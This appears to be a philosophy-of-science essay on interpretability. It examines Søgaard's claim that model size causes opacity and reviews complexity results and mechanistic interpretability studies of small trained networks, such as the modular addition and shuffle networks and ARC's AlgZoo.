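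One of Søgaard's two answers is a small tree that takes the probability from a Naive Bayes classifier and returns "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The tree is nonlinear, so he thinks Zerilli would have to call it unintelligible, which is absurd. But Zerilli writes that a model is intelligible so long as it is linear, which leaves open whether some nonlinear models are too. His list of intelligible models includes random forests, which are nonlinear. Still, the example shows that linearity can't be the whole reason people can inspect a model.

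Søgaard also argues that networks are no harder to inspect than decision trees, because we can generally translate a network into a tree, as Aytekin argued in 2022. If networks were always unintelligible, Søgaard says, trees would be too, and only size can resolve this paradox. We can check the translation on the exclusive-or network. Its tree tests whether x1 + x2 is greater than 0 and whether it is greater than 1, and its three leaves contain the formulas 0, x1 + x2 and 2 − x1 − x2.

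The translation works less well for the digit network. Each of its 100 hidden units may be on or off, so the tree may need a leaf for each of up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. An ordinary tree, such as a bank's, tests whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, while this one would test whether a weighted sum of 784 pixels is positive. A translation preserves the outputs, but it doesn't have to preserve the size or give the tests a meaning. We can therefore hold that ordinary trees are intelligible and translated networks are not, without relying on size alone.

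This dispute is partly about what inference-opacity means. If it means that a model is not fathomable, size is sufficient almost by definition, because nobody can contemplate a million parameters at once without a way to summarise them. If it instead means that a model is not intelligible, a Naive Bayes classifier with a million weights is a counterexample to Søgaard's thesis. Duede takes an intermediate position, that intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on how fathomable the model is. On this view, a linear model with a million weights would be harder to understand than one with ten, but easier than a network with a million.

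### Large models that follow a simple pattern

Søgaard's example of a transparent tree, which is for coloured shapes, has two features with two values each. Suppose we extend it to 20 features, coded as 0 or 1, and have it return 1 whenever an odd number of them are 1. With two features, this is exclusive-or. With 20, the tree needs all 1,048,576 leaves, because changing any one feature changes the answer, so no path can stop early. The tree now has 2.1 million parameters, but it is still transparent because the odd-number rule explains every output.

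Now suppose somebody keeps the same million tests but sets each leaf's answer by tossing a coin. The parameter count is the same, and each output still takes 20 tests, but no single sentence describes all the outputs. Any difference in opacity between the two trees must come from something other than the number of parameters. The first tree's function also doesn't require a large model, because 19 connected copies of the exclusive-or network can compute it with 171 parameters in total.

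An expert given the first tree without its definition would have to discover the pattern. They might guess it from a few dozen paths, but they couldn't check all the leaves by hand, though software could in seconds. Whether the tree is transparent "upon inspection" may therefore depend on whether experts may use software. But it would be odd to call the tree opaque after they had found the pattern.

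We can explain some large systems while leaving out nearly all the detail. The forum post *deep neural networks are not opaque* compares describing a network by its weights to describing a gas by its atoms. We understand a gas through quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume, and the post suggests that networks have similar quantities. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a board and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. We can explain this from the rule without following any particular coin, and the explanation is no longer for a larger board. These comparisons support the idea that a large system can have a short explanation, but they don't show that any given network has one. Sullivan is also mainly concerned with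 whether a model helps people understand the world, not with whether they understand the model.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, make a related point about the four-colour theorem. By their count, Appel and Haken's program took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, but at any moment Appel and Haken could, in principle, have said which case it was checking and how. If a network judged the same cases, we might know which one it was working on but not how it was judging it. A program's steps aren't parameters, so this doesn't directly refute Søgaard's thesis, but it does count against his premise that people can't explain what they can't hold in mind.

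Søgaard could restrict his thesis to models whose size is irreducible. But if "irreducible" means that no account of the model is short enough for people to grasp, the restricted thesis is trivially true, because it is only the claim that people can't explain models that have no explanation they can grasp.

If we call a model irreducible when its description length is high, the thesis is no longer trivial, but it is doubtful. If a telephone directory lists a million names with seven-digit numbers that follow no pattern, any exact description of the numbers takes about 23 million bits. Yet nobody finds a directory opaque. It gives a particular number for a name because the two are printed side by side, and there is nothing more to understand. The tree with coin-toss answers is much like a directory that takes 20 questions to consult. A person can't summarise it because it has no pattern, so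 no pattern is hidden from them. The restricted thesis also misses some opaque models, since a network whose parameters come from a random-number generator can have a very short description.

A better version would apply only to models that have a pattern too complicated for people to use. This fits what most people fear about large language models. It also makes the pattern's complexity the source of the opacity, and a large parameter count allows such a pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

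### Adding parameters and nothing else

To isolate the effect of size, Søgaard has to add parameters to a model without changing anything else that could make it opaque. This is impossible with an ordinary Naive Bayes classifier. With two classes and yes-or-no features, it has two probabilities for each feature, plus one for how common the classes are, so reaching a million parameters means adding about half a million features. Trees can grow without new features by testing the same ones at more thresholds, but each new test adds a condition that the effects of other tests may depend on.

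Søgaard treats the number of inputs as one aspect of size, but two models with the same parameter count can have very different numbers of inputs and interactions. For example, a model that takes 784 pixels as input, with one weight for each pixel and one for each pair of pixels, has 784 + 306,936 = 307,720 weights. A linear model with 307,720 inputs and one weight for each has the same number. Working out how a change to one input affects the score takes one weight in the linear model, but in the model with pairs it takes 784 weights and the values of all the other pixels.

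We can also add parameters to a network without adding inputs or changing the function. In the exclusive-or network, we replace each hidden unit with a million copies and divide the outgoing weights by a million. The network now has 8,000,001 parameters and the same four outputs. The old explanation still works if we add that every hidden unit has a million copies. Søgaard might object that this is not a natural way to enlarge a network, and his test does require us to add a property in the most natural way. But the natural ways of enlarging a model also add inputs or interactions, so these may be the reason a model becomes opaque in his test.

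Søgaard considers the general objection that networks are opaque because they combine several properties. Duede and Davey hold a similar view, attributing the opacity of trained networks "in large part" to extremely high dimensionality together with nonlinearity, and also to the partly random process by which training sets the weights.

The digit network supports them. Without its ReLU functions, its two layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. We could then replace its 79,510 parameters with 7,850, made up of one weight for each pair of pixel and digit, plus ten biases. We could print the weights as ten pictures, each showing which pixels count for or against one digit. An expert could look at the picture for 7 and see roughly what raises its score, even though nobody could hold 7,840 weights in mind as separate numbers. With the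 ReLU functions, a pixel's effective weight depends on which hidden units are on, so no single set of ten pictures is right for every image.

Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five properties, since many have no nonlinear functions and others use parameters that can take only two values. This doesn't answer the objection, because a network without nonlinear functions collapses in the way just described, which makes it easier to explain, as Duede and Davey would predict.

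Søgaard next says that other methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. He lists five, and says that people usually consider some of them inference-transparent. One is the online random forest, which combines many decision trees and updates them as data arrives. This reply conflicts with his thesis. If large random forests are transparent, then size isn't sufficient for inference-opacity. If they are opaque, as his thesis implies, then their reputation for transparency is mistaken and he can't use it as evidence. The reputation may well be mistaken, since a forest of 500 balanced trees with 1,024 leaves each contains about half a million tests and applies 5,000 of them to every input. Søgaard adds that *small* online random forests are clearly transparent. That supports his claim that instrumentality and incrementality don't jointly cause inference-opacity, but it leaves open whether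 size causes it only in combination with other properties.

He also reports finding no small models that are inference-opaque. Even if none exist, that would show only that a model must be large to be inference-opaque, not that being large is enough.

### What the argument establishes

Søgaard admits that he has not proved that size is the only sufficient source of opacity, which would require ruling out every other possible source. More seriously, he has not shown that size is sufficient. If it were, every model above some parameter count would be opaque, but the tree for odd numbers and the network with a million copies of each unit can grow without limit and still be explained in the same way.

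If we grant him that transparency requires an overall explanation that a person can hold in mind, his argument does establish the weaker conclusion that a decision tree with a million tests and no usable summary is inference-opaque, even though it uses discrete tests on familiar features and has no hidden units. This is a good reason to think that models other than neural networks can be opaque in this way. Developers who replace a network with a tree of that size therefore can't assume the system is now transparent, even though they can give a customer the 20 tests behind any one decision.

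## Does explaining a network become computationally harder as it grows?

Nobody can hold a decision tree with a million tests in mind, but a computer can search it for a short explanation of a particular decision. A computer could search a neural network in the same way, and size would be much less of an obstacle if these searches were always fast. How long a search takes depends on what we are looking for, so computer scientists replace "explain this output" with questions that have exact answers.

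### Three questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Or they might learn that the software rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal. For a model whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, these explanations answer three different questions:

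- Smallest change: how few inputs do we have to flip to change the output?
- Smallest sufficient set: how few inputs do we have to fix at their present values to guarantee the output, whatever the others are?
- Number of completions: if we fix some inputs and leave the rest open, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever 5x1 + 3x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1. The total is 10. Setting x1 to 0 lowers it to 5, so the smallest change that alters the output is a single flip. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees a total of only 5, and fixing any other single input guarantees even less, so no single input is sufficient. Fixing both x1 and x2 guarantees 8, so these two are a smallest sufficient set. If we fix only x1, seven of the eight completions still give the output 1. The exception is when all the other inputs are 0.

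To find the sufficient set, we added the inputs in order of their contributions, largest first, until the total was high enough. This works for any weighted sum with a threshold. No other set of the same size can guarantee a higher total, so if the largest contributions fall short, every set of that size does. Sets can tie, though, as in the example, where x1 and x3 guarantee exactly 6, and so do x1 and x4.

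The same procedure works for a million features. Sorting a million contributions takes about 20 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in under a second.

It also works for Naive Bayes, because taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from their opinions of four stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "young". For each opinion, the algorithm calculates how much it adds to the score for "young" compared with whichever opinion of that station favours "young" least. The contributions are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. To guarantee "young", the contributions of the opinions we fix must add up to more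 than 12.26, and the first two add up to 12.33. So liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are sufficient, whatever the listener thinks of the other two.

Marques-Silva and his co-authors tested the algorithm on classifiers for 37 datasets, and it never took more than a few tens of microseconds to find one explanation. An earlier exact method could process only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

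### Which questions are hard for which models?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as feasible if it has a polynomial-time algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can with a completed sudoku. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and they are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

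Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. Binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and the comparison includes only those that never test the same feature twice on one path. Perceptrons are weighted sums with a threshold, like the rule above. Multilayer networks have at least one hidden layer of ReLU units.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
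|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, only a "no" answer is easy to check. One completion with a different output proves that a set is insufficient, but to prove that it is sufficient we have to show that no completion changes the output. Finding a smallest sufficient set in a network belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a level above NP, because we have to search for a set and check all the completions of each candidate.

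Multilayer networks come last or joint last in every row because they can compute any logical formula. The hidden unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) in the exclusive-or network computes "and", while a unit ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". With enough of these units, we can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when a completed sudoku grid obeys the rules. If we then fix the printed digits, the number of completions that give 1 is the number of solutions to the puzzle. A fast general method for counting such completions for any network would therefore solve sudokus of any size, along with every other problem in NP.

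Neither of the simpler models is easier to analyze for every question. To find the smallest change to an input that would change a tree's answer, a computer can count how many features it would have to flip to reach each leaf with the opposite answer. For the tree with 20 levels, this takes at most about 21 million comparisons. Counting completions is also easy in a tree, because every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the computer can count the completions for each leaf separately and add the counts.

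Finding a smallest sufficient set in a tree is much harder. The fixed features have to block every path to a leaf with the opposite answer, and each feature blocks different paths. Choosing the feature that blocks the most paths may be a mistake if two others would together block every path. How much a feature contributes depends on which others are fixed, so we can't rank the features once, as we can in a perceptron.

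Counting is difficult for perceptrons. One method is to go through the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations give each total. With 50 inputs and whole-number weights from 0 to 1,000, there are at most 50,001 totals to record. If the weights have 20 digits, nearly every one of the 10¹⁵ combinations may give a different total. Both cases have 50 weights, so the difficulty comes from the number of digits in each weight. Barceló and colleagues also show that the count can be approximated in polynomial time for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

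### What happens when features interact?

Suppose a network has 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and we know nothing about its structure. To count how many combinations of inputs give the output 1, we may have to try all 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At a billion a second, this takes 13 days. Finding a smallest sufficient set by brute force means trying every completion of every set. There are about 7 × 10²³ cases, which would take 23 million years at the same rate.

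With 100 inputs, even the count would take 40 trillion years. In a perceptron, sorting the contributions takes about 280 comparisons for 50 inputs and about 660 for 100. Doubling the inputs therefore adds little computation in a perceptron but makes the search infeasible in the other structure. Clever algorithms are much faster than brute force on many networks, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

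More recent work traces the difficulty to interactions between features. An additive network has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. It can learn that a credit score rises with age until 50 and then falls, but this curve has to be the same for rich and poor applicants. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which some of the small networks take several features at once. It measures the work in verification queries, each of which asks a program to prove that a network's output keeps some property over a whole range of inputs, and can be slow on its own. For a purely additive network, the number of queries needed to find a smallest sufficient set grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the small networks can combine features, even in groups no larger than some fixed number, the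 problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general.

Their own example shows what goes wrong. Three inputs have the values 1, 0 and 1. One part of the network depends on x1 and x2, the other depends on x2 and x3, and the output is positive if their sum is. Suppose that we fix x1 and x3 and let x2 vary:

| x2 | Part with x1 and x2 | Part with x2 and x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
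| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 in both cases, so x1 and x3 are sufficient. But if we find each part's worst case separately and add them, we get −4 and wrongly conclude that x2 has to be fixed too. This can't happen in a purely additive network, because no two parts share a feature.

Refaeli and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. If the groups of features overlap only a little, their algorithm finds a smallest sufficient set with a manageable amount of computation. Otherwise, it can still add up the separate worst cases, which always produces a sufficient set but may include unnecessary features like x2. On nine benchmarks, their methods found much smaller sets than the usual procedure of dropping one feature at a time, and the networks were more accurate than purely additive ones.

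An additive network whose small networks are wide enough can have as many parameters as a network with interactions. So we can't tell from the parameter count alone which kind a network is.

### Does it help to keep a network shallow?

A hard problem can become manageable if a certain number stays small. For example, an algorithm might take 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the network and k is the number of layers. With ten layers and n equal to a million, it takes about a billion steps, which a computer can easily do. An algorithm that took nᵏ steps would need 10⁶⁰. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like the first, where the explosive growth depends only on k.

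Explaining a network can be hard even when it has few layers. The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold for networks with a small fixed number of layers, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham later proved that finding small sufficient sets is hard even with one hidden layer. Depth does seem to add some difficulty. Using a finer classification of hard problems, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This assumes that the weights don't have too many digits and that the levels of the classification really differ, which nobody has proved. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is harder for 12 layers than for 6.

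*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) cites Barceló's paper as support for the claim that smaller, shallower models tend to be more interpretable. Barceló's paper gives limited support for the claim about shallower models, but it doesn't compare small networks with large ones of the same depth.

### Finding the responsible part of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually ask about a network's units instead of its inputs. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. If 10 units were enough to explain a behaviour, the network's thousands of other units would matter mainly because researchers would have to find the 10 among them. GPT-2 small has 36,864 units in the middle of its feed-forward stages, and there are about 10³⁹ ways to choose 10 of them.

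Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a circuit of limited size that matches the whole network's output on one particular input is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look right on test data can fail on other inputs. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

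They then limited the number of layers, the number of input and output units, the largest weight and bias, and the size and shape of the circuit itself. Even with all these limits together, the problem remained intractable. They did not limit the network's width. If depth and width are both limited, so is the number of units, and a computer can try every set of them. There are about a million sets for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Size does contribute to the difficulty here, since a network with few enough units is always easy to search.

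Their proofs concern plain multilayer networks. Language models contain such networks in their feed-forward stages, so the results also apply to searches for unit-level circuits in those models. In an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), the same three researchers used similar results to argue against the hope that full access to a network's inner workings offers cognitive scientists a shortcut to theories of the mind.

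Some questions about units remain easy to answer in large networks. To find the units that respond strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to pictures of cats, we can run the network on both sets of pictures and read off the values. We can also quickly find a circuit and one unit that is essential to it. Suppose we remove the units one by one in a fixed order. The full network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single removal must break it. The units present just before that removal form the circuit, and the removed unit is essential to it. A computer can find such a point among a million units in about 20 checks by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

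A circuit found this way may still contain many unnecessary units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network of six parts. Part A passes on x2, and B and C each pass on x1. D and E each compute the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and F is always 0. The network's output is the exclusive-or of all six parts. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output is just x2.

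| Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing some particular part breaks it | A, B, C, D, E |
| Removing any single part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Removing any group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | A |

If we test one part at a time, the circuit of A, B and C looks as small as possible, even though B and C only cancel each other. Stricter requirements also need more checks. For the weakest requirement in the table, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but for the algorithm that guarantees that every single part matters, it grows with the square of the size. For a million parts, that means about 20 checks versus about a trillion. Each check can also be slow, because Hadad and colleagues want proof that the circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs.

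### Worst cases and useless explanations

These hardness results are all about worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every network, assuming that NP-complete and similar problems are hard, but trained networks may be much easier to explain than the ones in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have internal structure that makes them easier to explain, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They cite cases in which different search methods disagree or find circuits that don't match the network. These cases give their view some support, but could also be the result of poor methods.

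The comparison between kinds of model is also peculiar because it measures running time against the size of the model. Suppose we replace a network with 50 binary inputs by a table that lists the output for each of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible inputs. All the questions can now be answered in polynomial time, because the table is so long that even brute force takes fewer steps than the square of its length. But the table is no easier to explain than the network. Trees have some of the same advantage over networks, because a tree that computes the same function may need far more parameters.

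An explanation that a computer finds quickly can also be too long for a person. Sorting is just as fast when a problem lacks what Søgaard calls a sparse solution, but it may then return half a million features, which nobody could take in. There can also be too many explanations. For each of 94,174 cases, Marques-Silva and colleagues listed up to a million sufficient sets from which no feature could be dropped. They found 29,000 per case on average. A bank with that many explanations for rejecting an applicant could truthfully give any one of them.

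An explanation may be shorter if the fixed features only have to guarantee the output for, say, 95% of completions, but it can also be harder to find. In a decision tree, a computer can find a sufficient set with no unnecessary features in polynomial time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the version that allows exceptions is NP-hard.

Finally, the formal questions are about single decisions, so answering them may not reveal the general rule a model follows. The odd-number tree with 20 features is an example. For every input, the smallest change that alters the output is to flip any one feature, and the smallest sufficient set contains all 20. If fewer are fixed, exactly half of the completions give 1. A computer can find all these answers easily, but a person could read thousands of them without noticing that the tree tests whether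 an odd number of features are 1.

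## Can a small network be opaque?

Søgaard found no small models that are inference-opaque, and he proposes what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis, that none exist. A single small, opaque network would refute it. Before looking for one, we have to decide what counts as small and what counts as inspection.

We can call a network small if a person could work out one of its outputs by hand in a single sitting of about 4,000 steps. For a network that uses each weight once, this allows a few thousand parameters. The limit can't depend on whether experts understand the network, because that would make the hypothesis true by definition. Søgaard indirectly suggests a looser limit when he remarks that a network pruned from a million parameters to 50,000 is still too large to be transparent.

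The phrase "upon inspection" sets no limit on time or tools. If experts get only a calculator and a day, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, since few people could explain a trained network with several hundred parameters that quickly. The hypothesis is most likely to be true if experts get software and unlimited time, but it is then harder to refute, because experts who have failed so far may still succeed.

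### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success in explaining a whole trained network concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

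The network has a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, giving it about 227,000 parameters. A person would need about 277,000 steps, or 96 eight-hour days, to calculate one answer by hand. The network is therefore not small by parameter count or by the amount of hand calculation it requires.

Nanda and his co-authors found that it carries out the following algorithm:

1. It turns each input into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
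2. It adds the two angles using the school formulas cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. Sums above 113 cause no trouble, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the start.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.

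One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answer would always score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

The team checked this account in several ways. They looked for repeating patterns in the embeddings and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies are used to any significant extent, 5 of which matter later in the network. They also found that the weights leading from the hidden units to the answers match a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

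The most convincing checks involved changing the network and measuring the effect. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 433 units with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, although it should have risen if the explanation had left out something important. Blocking the ten wave patterns raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

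The account shows that the hidden units produce something close to products of sines and cosines, but it doesn't explain how they do so when a ReLU can't multiply two inputs. Yip and colleagues (2024) later proposed that the units in a related network do this by each contributing one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve.

A trained network with 227,000 parameters thus has a four-step explanation. This counts against the view that size is sufficient for opacity. But it doesn't test whether small networks can be opaque, and other researchers soon found that similar networks don't all work the same way.

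### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the algorithm above the Clock. It found that networks with a similar structure often use a different algorithm, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling 1 also gives 2, which is correct because 11 + 3 = 14. Finding a midpoint takes only an addition, so the network doesn't have to multiply the two inputs together. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because the midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. Networks can handle these cases by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may not be at another.

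This weakness gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. A Pizza network's confidence drops when the inputs are nearly opposite, while a Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on how far apart they are. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, they saw sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once. So an expert who had studied one network could easily be wrong to assume that the next worked the same way.

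*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions share a single, more abstract algorithm. That could be true even though the Clock and the Pizza differ, just as two sorting programs can both use merge sort but divide the list differently. Inference-opacity depends less on which description is most fundamental than on whether experts can give a correct one for the network they are studying.

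### Networks that combine shuffles

The disagreement was more serious for networks that learn group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some third shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the third.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the Clock to this task. Mathematicians can assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks multiply the matrices for the two inputs and then pick the shuffle whose matrix best matches the result. Rotations of a circle are also matrices of this kind, so the Clock is a special case.

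Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), examined networks with one hidden layer trained to combine shuffles of five and six cards. In their account, the hidden units sort shuffles into sets called cosets. For five cards, one set contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. Two shuffles combined belong to this set if the first moves the top card to a place from which the second moves it to third. After enough tests of this kind, only one shuffle remains. They pointed out that Chughtai and colleagues had claimed a different algorithm for the same problem, although both teams had analysed the weights and run experiments on the networks.

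### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

One way to settle such a dispute is to compare what each explanation lets us prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, we can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists, without understanding how it works.

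A person who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof. The network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, so we can group the lists by their last number, their largest number and one competing number, and check only the worst case in each group. There are about 64³, or 262,000, groups, which makes the proof roughly 64 times shorter.

Gross and his co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks had. The weights contain small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a short proof has to assume that these add up in the worst possible way. Part of what these networks do still has no short explanation, even though they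 have only about 8,000 parameters.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Gross and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the shuffling networks. They couldn't derive a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. Their own explanation combines elements of both and led to a proof that could be checked three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on five cards.

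This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, but they weren't necessarily false. An explanation can be right about what the network mainly does but say too little about its errors to support a proof. The new account also didn't give a 95% guarantee for the other 55% of networks, which may work differently or may just be harder to prove things about.

### When thousands of explanations fit

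In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with 18 weights that computes exclusive-or using two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for explanations that treat the units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or".

In the nine-parameter exclusive-or network, for example, the unit h2 acts as an "and" gate, while h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", h1 is an "or" gate, and the output is "or, but not and". If we count only 2 as "on", h1 becomes a second "and" gate. That reading fails because (0, 0) and (0, 1) would both leave both gates off but lead to different outputs.

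Far more readings remain possible for the network with 18 weights. Méloux and his co-authors first looked for parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each part had about 536 possible readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers then started with two possible algorithms and looked for units that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when someone changes the units' values. This gave another 159 explanations, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

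The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Explanations starting from parts of the network (median) | Explanations starting from algorithms (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation of the first type, and fewer than 2% had exactly one of the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

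These figures don't show that a network with 18 weights is opaque. It has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an expert can write down every intermediate value. Insisting on logic gates also throws away information, because the values 1 and 2 may have different effects later in the network even though both count as "on". And exclusive-or is too simple for the tests to distinguish well between explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to large language models, although they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

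The result matters for claims that researchers have explained other small networks. The evidence for such claims is usually that an explanation passed tests like these, and here thousands of incompatible explanations passed. The tests on the modular addition network were more demanding, since they covered all 12,769 pairs and involved precise numerical predictions.

### A network with 432 parameters

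The best candidate for a small opaque network comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, released the collection in early 2026 and challenged other researchers to explain the networks. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

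The smallest of these reads two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC's explanation of it is easiest to follow in a version with slightly tidied weights. After the first number x1, the two hidden units hold u = ReLU(x1) and v = ReLU(−x1), so u − v is always x1. After the second number x2, they hold:

- u′ = ReLU(x2 − u + v) = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- v′ = ReLU(u − v − x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2)

If u′ is above 0, the second number is larger, so the first number is the second-largest; if v′ is above 0, the first number is larger, so the second number is the second-largest. In the trained version, two quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated that the network should make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, which is very close to the rate in tests.

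The next network takes three numbers as input and has 32 parameters. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this one. The network that takes ten numbers has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and ARC does not fully understand it despite substantial effort.

This network is small enough that a person can calculate one output by hand in about 2,600 steps, which takes a little over seven hours. It is recurrent, so it uses the same weights again for each new number. That isn't what makes it hard, because an equivalent ordinary network, with a separate copy of the weights for each number, would still have only about 2,600 weights.

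ARC has worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds that number. A third holds the largest number so far minus the latest. Two more hold the same difference, but each leaves one particular earlier position out of the maximum. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC hasn't found what they do. The approximations also get worse as the units get more complicated.

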